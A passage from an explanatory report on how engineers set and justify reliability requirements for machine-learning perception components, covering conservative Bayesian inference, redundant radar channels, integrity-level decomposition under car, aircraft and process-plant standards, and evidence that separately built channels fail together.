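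Littlewood and Strigini show that if we know only that a system has run for some period without failing, the chance that it will run for another period of the same length without failing is about 50%. Stronger predictions need other kinds of evidence.

For conventional software, Bloomfield and Rushby find evidence in the design that the program contains few or no faults. Engineers examine whether the specification meets the safety requirements, whether the program implements the specification, and whether anything else in the program could do harm. For example, they can check that a routine brakes at every distance below a threshold without testing each one. This work gives them confidence in the program, and a practicable amount of testing then adds to that confidence.

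Littlewood and Strigini are more sceptical about how much confidence such work can justify. If a development method has produced ten highly reliable systems in ten attempts, and nothing else is known about it, their formula still gives a one-in-twelve chance that the next system will not be highly reliable. They concluded in 1993 that no method could validate the highest levels of reliability for complex software. Bloomfield and Rushby point to the safety record of commercial aircraft, which is evidence that the combined approach works, although that record became available only after the aircraft entered service.

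Trained models offer far less design evidence on either view, because a neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of weights set by training. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge progress in linking groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but think it is still some way short of what assurance needs.

### How much prior confidence can save

Bayesian inference lets engineers use test results to update their beliefs about a component. They first express those beliefs as a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. But people find it hard to state a complete distribution, and a convenient guess at its shape may give a dangerously optimistic answer.

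Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the guess. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, let an assessor state just one belief, such as 99% confidence that a component fails at most once in 100,000 demands. They then use the least favourable distribution consistent with it. In this case there is a 99% chance that the component fails exactly once in 100,000 demands and a 1% chance that it fails every time. If y is the claimed failure probability and x is the assessor's doubt, the chance of failure on the next demand is at most

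y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy.

With these figures the result is about one in 100, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Bishop and colleagues examined an informal argument they had met in practice, that an assessor who is 99% confident of one in 100,000 can treat one in 1,000 as certain. Without further evidence, that argument is too optimistic by a factor of ten.

Successful tests quickly reduce this penalty, because a component that always fails would fail the first test. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the site vehicle's detector meets the limit of one in 100,000 and has no view about how bad it might otherwise be. The worst-case chance of failure at the next encounter is about one in ten before any tests, and about one in 43,000 after 3,000 encounters without a failure. That is still more than twice the limit, but it is far lower than the same 3,000 encounters could justify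 without the initial 90% confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby use a stronger form of prior confidence for conventional systems. They say that if engineers are 95% confident that a system contains no faults, n hours without a failure make another 10n hours without one likely. In the least favourable case, the probability is about 96%. But the engineers could already claim 95% before testing, since a system without faults never fails. If they start with only 50% confidence, the same test gives them about 60%. The prediction therefore depends almost entirely on the quality of the design evidence.

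Nobody can claim to be 95% confident that a learned detector has no faults, because all such detectors are known to miss some people. A developer would have to justify a weaker belief, such as the 90% confidence in the example, with evidence other than the trials that will later update it. One possible source is the work of Dong and colleagues, who measure how often small changes to an input make a classifier give the wrong answer. This shows something about how a model behaves between its test images, but much less than a proof would show about a program. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), work that applied conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars found circumstances in which road testing could not show the required safety.

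The method is conservative only for a particular claim. Salako and Muhammad stress that the least favourable distribution changes with the claim, the observations and the statistical model. An assessor who has found the least favourable distribution for a claim about the next 1,000 encounters cannot reuse it to put an upper limit on the failure probability.

### What a second channel saves

If neither testing nor prior confidence can support one failure in 100,000, the engineers can look for another part of the vehicle to share the requirement. Suppose they add a radar channel that can stop the vehicle on its own and fails once in 100 encounters. If it fails independently of the detector, both fail together with a probability equal to the product of their separate failure probabilities. The detector may then fail once in 1,000 encounters, because

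1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

The detector now needs 3,000 failure-free encounters instead of 300,000, which takes a month at the site with 100 encounters a day. The radar channel needs another 300. Each test has a 5% chance of passing a channel that is too unreliable, so the confidence that both figures hold may be as low as 90%, but a modest increase in testing would correct that.

Engineers made a similar change at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain in the early 1990s. The reactor has a primary protection system based on software and a simpler secondary system built in hardware, and either can shut it down. The software was originally allowed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but Bishop and colleagues report that nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant's safety case then found that one in 1,000 would be enough,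 partly because the secondary system could support a stronger claim. Regulators accepted the revised figure based on the software's development process and extensive analysis of its code. After the reactor was licensed, representative testing supported the one-in-1,000 claim with high confidence. At 99% confidence, such a change reduces the number of failure-free tests needed from about 46,000 to 4,600.

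The engineers at Sizewell looked for a lighter requirement because they couldn't support the original one. That is legitimate if the claim for the secondary system is sound in its own right, but it tempts engineers to overstate what the secondary system can do.

A lighter requirement also adds an assumption. On the site vehicle, the engineers now rely on the radar to catch 99 of every 100 people the detector misses. Suppose it catches only 90, perhaps because both channels are less reliable when someone stands partly behind a stack of pipes. The vehicle then fails once in 10,000 encounters, ten times its limit, although the detector and the radar can each pass their tests. Even if the engineers tested both channels together in the same 3,000 encounters, they would have about a three-in-four chance of seeing no joint failure. If the detector misses no one, the test includes no case in which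 the vehicle needed the radar.

To check the assumption directly, the engineers would need to see the radar catch 300 people whom the detector had missed. At one miss in 1,000 encounters, collecting 300 misses would take about 300,000 encounters, the number they were trying to avoid. They could seek out situations in which the detector fails, but would then have to show that these resemble the situations in which it misses people in normal use.

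Butler and Finelli describe the same problem for two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the programs failed independently, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failures, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would overestimate the system's reliability a thousandfold.

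### When safety credit is justified

The argument for safety credit has four premises:

1. The other element protects against the same hazard as the ML component.
2. It works on the occasions when the ML component has failed.
3. Someone has shown how well it performs.
4. It can act in time to prevent the harm.

If they hold, engineers can calculate the ML component's new failure limit by dividing the system's permitted failure probability by the conditional failure probability, which is the chance that the other element fails when the ML component has failed. The radar's failure rate across all encounters equals this conditional probability only if the two channels fail independently.

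Engineers have to claim credit for a second sensor separately for each hazard, because it may not cover them all. A forward-facing radar, for example, cannot help a person who steps in front of the vehicle's rear wheels as it turns. Suppose that 5% of the detector's misses happen outside the radar's view, and that the radar fails once in 100 times within it. The probability that the radar also fails when the detector misses is then about 6%. The detector's limit becomes one failure in about 6,000 encounters, and the number of failure-free trials needed rises from 3,000 to about 18,000. A more reliable radar would hardly change this, because about 5 of the 6 percentage points come from misses outside its view. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking helped somewhat in rear-end collisions but not at all in sideways collisions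 at junctions.

A lighter requirement on the ML component assumes that its backup, whether a second channel or a human supervisor, will work when the component has failed. This assumption is false if something disables both channels. They may share a power supply, a dirty window or the software that interprets their readings, and even with no shared parts they may have trouble detecting the same people. A human supervisor may have stopped watching. Good results from ordinary operation are weak evidence that the backup will work when the detector fails, because most come from times when the detector was also working.

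A supplier's figure from a dry test track does not establish that a radar fails only once in 100 encounters on a muddy site. If an assessor is 95% confident in that failure rate on judgement alone, the formula from Bishop and colleagues again gives a worst-case failure probability of about 6%, because it allows for a 5% chance that the assessor is wrong and the radar fails every time.

Detection prevents a collision only if it comes early enough for the vehicle to stop. A vehicle moving at 5 metres per second and braking at 2.5 metres per second squared needs 5 metres to stop. If its radar recognises people only within 4 metres, the vehicle will hit them even if the radar detects every one. If a supervisor takes two seconds to react, the vehicle travels another 10 metres before braking, so the warning must come at least 15 metres from the person. The trials that support the one-in-100 figure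 must therefore measure whether the vehicle stopped before reaching the person.

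## How safety standards give credit for other components

When engineers set a component's requirement, they usually have to follow a safety standard as well as divide up failure probabilities. The standards for cars, aircraft and process plants each have their own rules on how much one component may reduce the requirement on another. The rules for cars and aircraft use grades, called integrity levels, instead of probabilities. These grades cover only some of the ways an ML component can fail.

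### What an integrity level covers

An integrity level sets how rigorously engineers must develop a component. Car makers use Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), which run from A to D, with D the strictest. A component that needs none of these levels is rated QM (quality management), and its maker follows ordinary quality procedures. Aircraft engineers use Development Assurance Levels (DALs), which run from E to A, with A the strictest. Industrial plants use safety integrity levels (SILs), which run from 1 up to 4.

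The grades exist because testing alone may not reveal design faults, such as a wrong sign in a formula. A higher level therefore requires more reviews, analysis and records. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) explains that each DAL translates into a set of process objectives, and that developers must produce more evidence for more critical functions. Aircraft engineers set limits on failure rates separately, per hour of operation. SILs include both process requirements and failure limits. For a shutdown function at SIL 2, engineers must follow the methods for that level and show that the function fails less than once in 100 demands.

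Car makers find the ASIL by rating each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily the driver or others can still avoid the harm). Only the worst rating on all three gives ASIL D, and each step down on any of them lowers the result by one grade until it reaches QM. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* lists an airbag that inflates without cause as ASIL D, a failed front camera as ASIL B, and the loss of both rear lights as ASIL A. Because controllability counts, the requirement is lower when the driver can easily avoid the harm, even without a second sensor.

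None of these ratings sets how often a correctly built detector may miss a person. On the site vehicle, a programmer might swap two coordinates, so that the detector draws its boxes in the wrong place, or a memory chip might fail. The trained model might also fail to recognise someone crouching in dust, even when the software and the chip work as designed. Rigorous development helps to find the swapped coordinates, and hardware analysis limits the risk from the chip, but neither makes the model better at recognising crouching people. The same trained model would miss the same people whether the software around it was built to ASIL B or ASIL D.

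ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, excludes this last problem. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* states in its scope that it "does not address the nominal performance" of electrical and electronic systems. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) recounts how engineers noticed the gap while revising the standard between 2016 and 2018. A car could violate a safety goal without any part failing, because a function was inadequate in some conditions. A separate working group wrote what became ISO 21448 to address such limitations, including those of ML.

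### Splitting a requirement in cars

Part 9 of ISO 26262 lets developers split a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent elements and build one or both of them to a lower grade. Engineers call this ASIL decomposition. The standard permits the following pairs:

| Original requirement | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C and A; B and B; D and QM |
| ASIL C | B and A; C and QM |
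| ASIL B | A and A; B and QM |
| ASIL A | A and QM |

If QM counts as 0 and the grades A to D count as 1 to 4, each pair adds up to the grade it replaces. This resembles multiplying two small failure probabilities, where the exponents add, and it likewise depends on the two elements being independent. Each element must also meet the original safety requirement by itself.

ISO 26262 covers road vehicles in series production, so it might not apply to the site vehicle, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose that failing to stop for a person is an ASIL D hazard. The engineers could build both the camera detector and the radar to ASIL B, or build the radar to ASIL D and leave the detector at QM. They could not build one to B and the other to A, because that pair replaces only an ASIL C requirement. Splitting the requirement lowers only the rigour of development. The limits on random hardware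 failures do not change, and the engineers still have to integrate and test the two elements at ASIL D.

To claim the lower grades, engineers must analyse dependent failures, which are failures that could defeat both elements. They must look for shared causes, such as a common power supply, and for failures that spread from one element to the other. For example, a faulty detector might flood a shared data link so that the radar's stop command arrives late. The 2018 edition of the standard added guidance on this analysis, including an annex with a framework for identifying such failures. But the standard does not cover nominal performance, so an analysis that follows only the standard could find the detector and the radar independent even though a stack of pipes hides the same people from both.

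An engineer cannot infer an element's detection rate from its ASIL. Two ASIL B elements can satisfy the rule for splitting an ASIL D requirement whether each misses one person in 1,000 or one in 20.

### Monitors and backups in aircraft

For civil aircraft, the corresponding rules are in ARP4754, a recommended practice for developing aircraft and their systems. Fenn and colleagues describe the 2010 edition. The current edition is ARP4754B. Its publisher, the engineering society SAE International, issued guidance on it in *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026).

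Typically, a simple monitor built to level A checks a complex function built to level C. The monitor can disconnect the function's output or mark it as invalid. This protects the aircraft from wrong outputs but not from loss of output, so it suits functions that the aircraft can do without for a time. Other functions also need a backup. The 2010 edition allowed a main function at level A with an independent backup at level C. Fenn and colleagues suggest reversing these levels for ML, with the conventional backup at level A and the ML function at level C.

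When the protection around an ML function has to reach level A, they list three conditions that current practice imposes:

1. The ML function must reach at least level C, and the engineers may take credit only once in the design.
2. The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the ML function under all operating conditions.
3. No failure of the ML function may cause the monitor to fail.

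Level C is the minimum for the ML function in an aircraft, whereas a car maker can split an ASIL D requirement into D and QM and assign only QM to the ML function. Aircraft developers can also take credit only once, while ISO 26262 allows repeated splits. For example, an ASIL D requirement can become C and A, and the C can then become B and A. In an aircraft, if engineers have already lowered a perception system from A to C because another system backs it up, they cannot use a monitor inside the perception system to lower the neural network's level again.

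The rule prevents companies that share the work from taking credit for the same component twice, which they can easily do by mistake. Suppose the maker of the site vehicle has already relaxed the perception system's limit to one failure in 1,000 encounters because of the separate radar. The perception system's supplier, which also knows about the radar, then relaxes the detector's limit by another factor of 100, to one in ten. The vehicle now fails once in 1,000 encounters, a hundred times as often as its limit allows, although each company made a reasonable calculation from the radar's true performance.

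The aviation condition on detecting failures is stricter than the requirement calculated for the site vehicle, because the monitor must detect every failure. The site vehicle's radar could miss one in 100 of the detector's failures, provided the detector failed rarely enough. Fenn and colleagues think that engineers could in principle keep ML failures from disabling the monitor by isolating it from the ML component. They find it unclear whether anyone can satisfy the other two conditions for ML. There is no generally accepted way to determine an ML component's failure rate or to demonstrate that it has reached a given level of assurance. A monitor also cannot easily detect failures on inputs that nobody expected to be difficult.

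They also notice a weakness in how engineers might specify such a monitor. The monitor may need to switch to the backup in conditions where the ML function performs badly, but its designers identify those conditions from tests during the ML function's development, which has only level C rigour. A level A monitor can therefore correctly implement an unreliable list of conditions. A similar problem arises if the monitor receives images that software inside the ML function has already cleaned up. The engineers then have to raise that software to level A or give the monitor its own inputs.

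Adding a second channel doesn't always earn credit. Fenn and colleagues examine a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft in which neural networks handle some inputs and a conventional lookup table handles those on which the networks perform poorly. Using the networks saves memory and power compared with a complete table. For any given input, only one of the two supplies the answer, so if either stops working, the aircraft loses collision avoidance for the inputs that component handles. The design therefore counts as a single channel when requirements are allocated, and the networks must meet the full assurance requirement.

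### The cap in process plants

IEC 61511, the safety standard for chemical plants and other process industries, lets engineers claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from a plant's ordinary control system if that system was not built to the standard. The control system keeps temperatures, pressures and levels where operators want them, and it often corrects a dangerous deviation before the dedicated safety system has to act. In effect, the limit requires engineers to assume that the control system fails at least once in every ten times the plant needs it.

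Suppose a valve that sticks open would overfill a tank once in ten years, and the company accepts one overfill in 50,000 years. The protection must reduce the risk by a factor of 5,000. Without credit for the control system, an automatic shutdown must provide all of that reduction, which requires SIL 3. If the control system receives the maximum credit, a factor of ten, the shutdown must reduce the risk by a factor of 500, and SIL 2 is enough. Plant records showing that the control system had caught 99 of the last 100 deviations would not raise the credit. To claim more than a factor of ten, the company would have to build that part of the control system to the standard.

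If the same cap applied to the site vehicle, the engineers could count on a radar not developed to a safety standard to catch only nine of every ten people the detector missed. The detector's limit would then be one failure in 10,000 encounters, and supporting that limit at 95% confidence would take 30,000 failure-free trials instead of 3,000. In a chemical plant, the cap would presumably also apply to an ML component used as an extra layer of protection, such as a model that looks for leaks in camera images. The plant could then claim modest, fixed credit for the model without justifying an exact failure rate for it.

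### Giving the ML component the lowest grade

Among the permitted splits of an ASIL D requirement, D and QM is the most tempting for a developer who uses ML, because the detector needs no safety grade when the radar carries the full one. If the radar can meet the safety requirement alone, the vehicle stops even when the detector fails, and evidence about the detector adds nothing to the argument. This is a pure case of Bloomfield and Rushby's dependability perspective. The railway standard EN 50128 led to a similar outcome by a different route. Delseny and colleagues reported in 2021 that it recommended AI only for software at SIL 0, below the four graded levels.

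The low grade also spares developers from producing evidence that is poorly suited to neural networks. At a high grade, software engineers measure how much of a program's structure their tests have exercised. In a neural network, every input exercises every neuron to some degree. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that a single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage. They add that engineers cannot trace individual weights to requirements as they trace lines of code. A developer who tried to build the detector to ASIL D might collect a lot of coverage data but learn little about which people the detector misses.

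But the argument assumes that the radar detects people reliably enough, and ASIL D does not establish that. A flawlessly built radar may still miss one person in 100, in which case the detector must miss no more than one in 1,000, even if the two fail independently. So the vehicle depends heavily on a component that has no safety requirement. The radar also cannot prevent needless braking, so the detector still needs a limit on false alarms unless something else can overrule it.

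The 2026 paper on low-graded AI, by four engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, gives an example in which the QM rating came from the hazard analysis rather than from a split. A car offers hands-off driving only on motorways, but its perception software mistakes an ordinary road beside a motorway for the motorway. If the driver accepts the offer, the car may leave its lane and hit something. The engineers rate the event at the middle level for severity (S2) and controllability (C2) and the second lowest for exposure (E2), which gives QM. They record the safety goal as "not safety relevant" because the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe.

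Under ISO 21448, the same event requires an assessment of the remaining risk, whatever the exposure, because it can cause injury and is not controllable in general. The QM rating is also sensitive to the assumptions in the hazard analysis. It would rise to ASIL A if the analysis assumed that a driver with no hands on the wheel could seldom recover in time (C3), and to ASIL B if such roads were also more common than the analysis assumed (E3).

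The example shows that a QM component can cause a hazard, but not that the risk in this case is too high. The engineers assume that the risk exceeds the acceptance criterion so that they can show what would follow. They then derive requirements for the software that decides whether the car is on a suitable road. The software must combine satellite positioning, camera and radar data, classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. The last two figures are far apart, because at five readings a second, the minimum set by another requirement, a 1% error rate means 1,800 wrong readings in ten hours.

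Even at the stricter figure of one false classification in ten hours, a car travelling at 100 km/h would make one every 1,000 kilometres. The paper's example of an acceptable risk is one undesired event per million kilometres, so the driver and the other parts of the car would have to keep at least 999 of every 1,000 false classifications from leading to such an event. The paper presents its figures as a proof of concept and has no evidence on whether the driver and those other parts would do so.

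The engineers accept that the component may keep its QM rating, rather than asking for a higher ASIL, provided that a separate analysis under ISO 21448 covers its performance. This answers the main objection to the low grade without asking developers for process evidence that has little value. Under this approach, a D and QM split lets developers build the detector's software with less rigour, but they still need a requirement on how many people it misses if the vehicle relies on it at all.

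Under ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, developers must use ISO 26262 to deal with random hardware faults and conventional design faults. ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for errors that arise because a model isn't good enough for its task. Developers may reduce the resulting risk by improving the model, changing the architecture around it, or both, but they must argue that the combination is effective. Richard Hawkins applies the specification to a stop-sign detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025). The requirements he quotes don't include a table of permitted pairs of integrity levels that would determine how much credit to give the surrounding architecture.

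Developers must also tell the engineers of the wider system about any AI safety requirement that the AI system does not fully meet, or meets only for some inputs. If the site vehicle's detector worked well by day but poorly at dusk, its developers would have to report this. The vehicle's engineers could then restrict work to daylight or look for a sensor that works at dusk. Under assumption A1.1 in AMLAS, a component's safety case takes its allocated requirements as correct. Reporting gives the engineers some protection against the weakness of that assumption, but only where someone has found the problem.

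### Published standards and drafts

Car makers can already use published documents on the performance limits of ML. In aviation, the main documents written for ML were still drafts or proposals, according to the latest available accounts.

| Document | Field | Status | Relevance to an ML component |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Cars | Published; due for revision | Design and hardware faults |
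| ISO 21448 (2022) | Cars | Published | Performance limits and foreseeable misuse |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Cars | Published specification | AI errors that ISO 26262 does not cover |
| ARP4754B / ED-79B | Aircraft | Published | Assurance levels for systems in general |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Aircraft and air traffic | Draft; publication planned for 2026 | Development of ML components up to DAL C |
| NPA 2025-07 | European aviation | Proposal of November 2025 | Detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness |
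| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 03 | European aviation | Proposal of June 2026 | Technical guidance on AI |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | All industries | Published report | Description of methods and risks |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | All industries | In development | Planned requirements, guidance and examples |

A developer must follow a standard when a regulator, a customer or a law requires it, or when the developer chooses to claim compliance, but publication alone does not make a standard compulsory.

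ARP6983, numbered ED-324 in Europe, will be the first joint standard from SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, on developing aircraft systems with ML. According to a presentation of the draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only models that are trained on labelled examples before deployment and do not change in use. It excludes human factors and any ML item that needs a level above C. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. The deliverables list in EUROCAE's *WG-114* gave the end of 2026 as the target.

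The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has taken a similar position. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, report that EASA will at first accept ML components only if they contain no items at level A or B, and that it allows no reduction in level just because the ML component is part of a larger system.

Because of these limits, an ML component could take part in the most critical functions only if it gets credit for something else that protects against its failures. A function whose failure could be catastrophic needs level A as a whole, which no ML component can yet claim under the draft standard. But ARP4754 assigns level C to a complex function behind a level A monitor, so an ML component could still be used there behind such a monitor. EASA's position on reductions may rule out this arrangement. It would remain possible if EASA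 excludes only reductions that no specific monitor or backup justifies, but if EASA excludes every reduction, developers will have to keep ML out of these functions for now.

The position may still change. In its paper for a regional aviation conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 and Issue 03 of its Concept Paper as proposals. NPA 2025-07 is a set of specifications that responds to the European Union's AI Act. Issue 03 extends earlier guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with little or no human intervention. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a further proposal applying the framework to particular areas of aviation would follow in 2026, but EASA's September paper does not list one.

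The US Federal Aviation Administration decides case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its agreement with Collins Aerospace, which employs one of them, on how to certify a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The function's assigned level, D, is near the bottom of the scale and already reflects the pilot's role, because the function only advises and the pilot always decides.

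For other industries, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) describes methods for using AI in safety functions and for using conventional safety functions to protect AI-controlled equipment. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements that developers could claim to meet. ISO and IEC plan to put requirements in Part 1 of TS 22440. The series was still in development in 2026, and the comment period for the draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed that April.

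As a more general principle, EASA's September paper recommends that the assurance effort reflect both the safety risk and how far people rely on the AI system. For AI tools that approved aviation organisations use in their work, it suggests that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If the organisation relies on an output without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. A maintenance company could use an unqualified model to search inspection photographs for cracks if inspectors also examined every photograph themselves. If they looked only at the photographs the model had flagged, they would be relying on it to find the cracks. The paper also warns that users may trust a system's outputs too much, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

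## Redundant channels and whether they fail together

The standards for cars and aircraft let engineers relax the requirement on one component only if another is sufficiently independent of it. The calculation for the site vehicle also relied on independence. It allowed the detector to miss one person in 1,000 by assuming that the radar, which fails once in 100 encounters, would fail no more often when the detector had missed someone. That assumption is often wrong, and even a modest error in it greatly changes the detector's requirement.

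### Redundancy, diversity and independence

A system has redundancy if two or more channels can do the same safety job. Some redundant channels are also diverse, which means they do the job in different ways, for example with different sensors, algorithms or training data. Their failures are independent if the failure of one channel doesn't change the probability that another fails, and diversity doesn't guarantee this.

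Two cameras of the same make, mounted side by side, are redundant. If a cable comes loose on one, the other still has the person in view. Such duplication works well against wear because identical parts tend to wear out at unrelated times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, from a NASA project, cautions that this does not automatically hold for software, whose failures come from design faults. The two cameras share a design and a viewpoint, so low sun will dazzle both.

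Two neural networks that process the same image can have quite different structures, which makes them diverse to some extent. But if they were trained on the same pictures, and none of the pictures shows a worker lying on the ground, both may overlook such a worker.

A camera network and a radar with a hand-written rule differ in both sensor and method, but they can still fail together in a situation that nobody foresaw. Suppose the rule discards weak, stationary echoes near the ground because most come from rubble. A worker who has collapsed under a plastic sheet may resemble nothing in the network's training images and may also return the kind of echo that the rule discards.

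### Why hard encounters produce joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985) that channels built by people who never communicate can still fail together, simply because some demands are harder than others.

For an encounter x, let a(x) be the probability that the detector misses the person and b(x) the probability that the radar does. Assume that the channels share no parts, so that in any given encounter the failure of one has no effect on the other. Both then fail in that encounter with probability a(x)b(x). To get the overall probability, we average this product over all encounters, weighted by how often each occurs:

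P(both fail) = E[a(x)b(x)] = E[a(x)] × E[b(x)] + Cov(a(x), b(x)).

E stands for the average. The first term on the right is the product of the two overall failure probabilities, which equals the probability that both channels fail if they fail independently. The covariance is positive if encounters that are hard for the detector also tend to be hard for the radar.

Suppose 1% of encounters on the site are hard, perhaps because of dust or because something partly hides the person. The numbers below are invented, but they keep the earlier calculation's failure rates of one in 1,000 for the detector and one in 100 for the radar.

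| Encounters | Number | Detector misses | Radar misses | Both miss (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99,000 | 20 | 750 | 0.15 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 80 | 250 | 20 |
| All | 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 | about 20 |

The vehicle fails to stop in about 20 of every 100,000 encounters, compared with one if the detector and radar failed independently. Nearly all of these failures happen in the hard encounters, where the detector misses 8% of people and the radar misses 25%. The correlation between the two channels' failures is only about 0.06 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they always fail together), which would hardly be worth reporting in many fields.

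Eckhardt and Lee considered programs from the same development process, for which the same demands are hard. The covariance then becomes a variance, which is never negative, so on average such programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts. Littlewood and Miller extended the result in 1989 to programs from different processes, where the covariance can also be negative. If the radar missed nobody in the 1,000 encounters that are hard for the detector, and all of its 1,000 misses fell among the others, the vehicle would fail only about once in 500,000 encounters. The possibility of negative covariance is the best argument for diversity. Engineers should look for a second channel that works well where the first works badly, and a low overall failure rate doesn't show that a channel meets this requirement.

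### The site vehicle's new target

When the detector misses someone in this example, the radar also fails about 20% of the time. To keep the vehicle within its limit, the detector may therefore miss only one person in 20,000, because

1/20,000 × 20% = 1/100,000.

Supporting that figure at 95% confidence takes 60,000 failure-free encounters, compared with 3,000 if the two channels failed independently. At 100 encounters a day, testing takes 600 days instead of 30. The radar is still worth having, because the detector would need 300,000 failure-free encounters without it, but it reduces the required number by a factor of five rather than 100.

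Even this target assumes that the 20% stays fixed while the detector improves, which it may not. A detector that misses one person in 20,000 misses five in 100,000. If its developers reached that rate by eliminating the misses in easy encounters first, all five will be in hard ones, where the radar fails 25% of the time. The vehicle then fails 1.25 times in 100,000 encounters and is over its limit again. The conditional failure probability depends on both channels, so engineers have to reconsider it whenever either one changes.

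Measuring it directly is still impractical. To support the 20% figure at 95% confidence, the radar would have to catch 14 people in a row that the other channel missed. At one miss per 20,000 encounters, that takes about 280,000 encounters. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, show that this difficulty is general. Even if two channels are uncorrelated, proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system.

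Engineers can do less testing if they stage the hard encounters and measure the radar in them. A few hundred trials would be enough to estimate its 25% failure rate there to within about five percentage points. If the radar does no worse in any other kind of encounter, it will fail in at most about 25% of the detector's misses, whatever mixture of encounters those misses come from. But this works only if the engineers have identified every kind of encounter that is hard for both channels, and they would not have staged the worker under the plastic sheet.

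### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Long before neural networks became a concern, some engineers hoped to get reliable software by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. Supporters argued that each version could then be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and someone suggested buying the versions from hobbyists by mail order. People now use the same argument to justify lighter requirements for ML components.

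Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs, each of which had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

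Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in about 1% of cases. But according to Knight and Leveson's statistics, two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, when independent failures would have produced about 126. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence with 99% confidence.

Their counts also yield a conditional failure probability. A program picked at random failed about once in 1,400 cases, and when it did, a second program picked at random also failed just under 2% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, that figure would have been about 0.05%. The second program still worked in 98% of the cases where the first failed, which is a large benefit, but the two failed together about 36 times as often as multiplying their failure rates would predict.

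The shared faults came mostly from difficult parts of the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever the second program failed, so did the first. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts they had found hardest.

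The experiment drew years of criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of multi-version software, and his former students. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote them as objecting to a casual programming process, classroom programmers, a small problem and too little testing. Avizienis also pointed to his own team's experiment, in which identical faults were rare.

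Knight and Leveson answered most of these criticisms well. Their programs failed in 0.07% of cases on average. Only one experiment from the critics' university had a published failure rate, and it was far higher, though Knight and Leveson concede that the test cases in that experiment may have been unusually hard. Avizienis's team had counted identical faults and had not reported how often the programs failed together. Knight and Leveson found that different faults in their own programs, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code, could cause failures on the same input. The NASA project, whose development methods resembled those of Avizienis's team, ran 20 programs on 921,000 cases and also found that they did not fail independently.

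Another objection was that a voting system gives a wrong result only if several versions make similar errors, since otherwise they disagree and the system can detect the problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer when one is needed has failed. The critics have a point about equipment that can always switch to a safe state. Swedish railways, for example, used two programs to control signals and turned the signals red if the results differed. But comparing results doesn't help when a detector and a radar both miss a person, because both report a clear path.

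Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for the problem they had chosen, and a single student exercise does not give a figure for other systems. But given their result, anyone who assumes independence has to justify it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, also judge the subjective arguments for independence too weak to replace tests that are infeasible to run.

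### Networks that make the same mistakes

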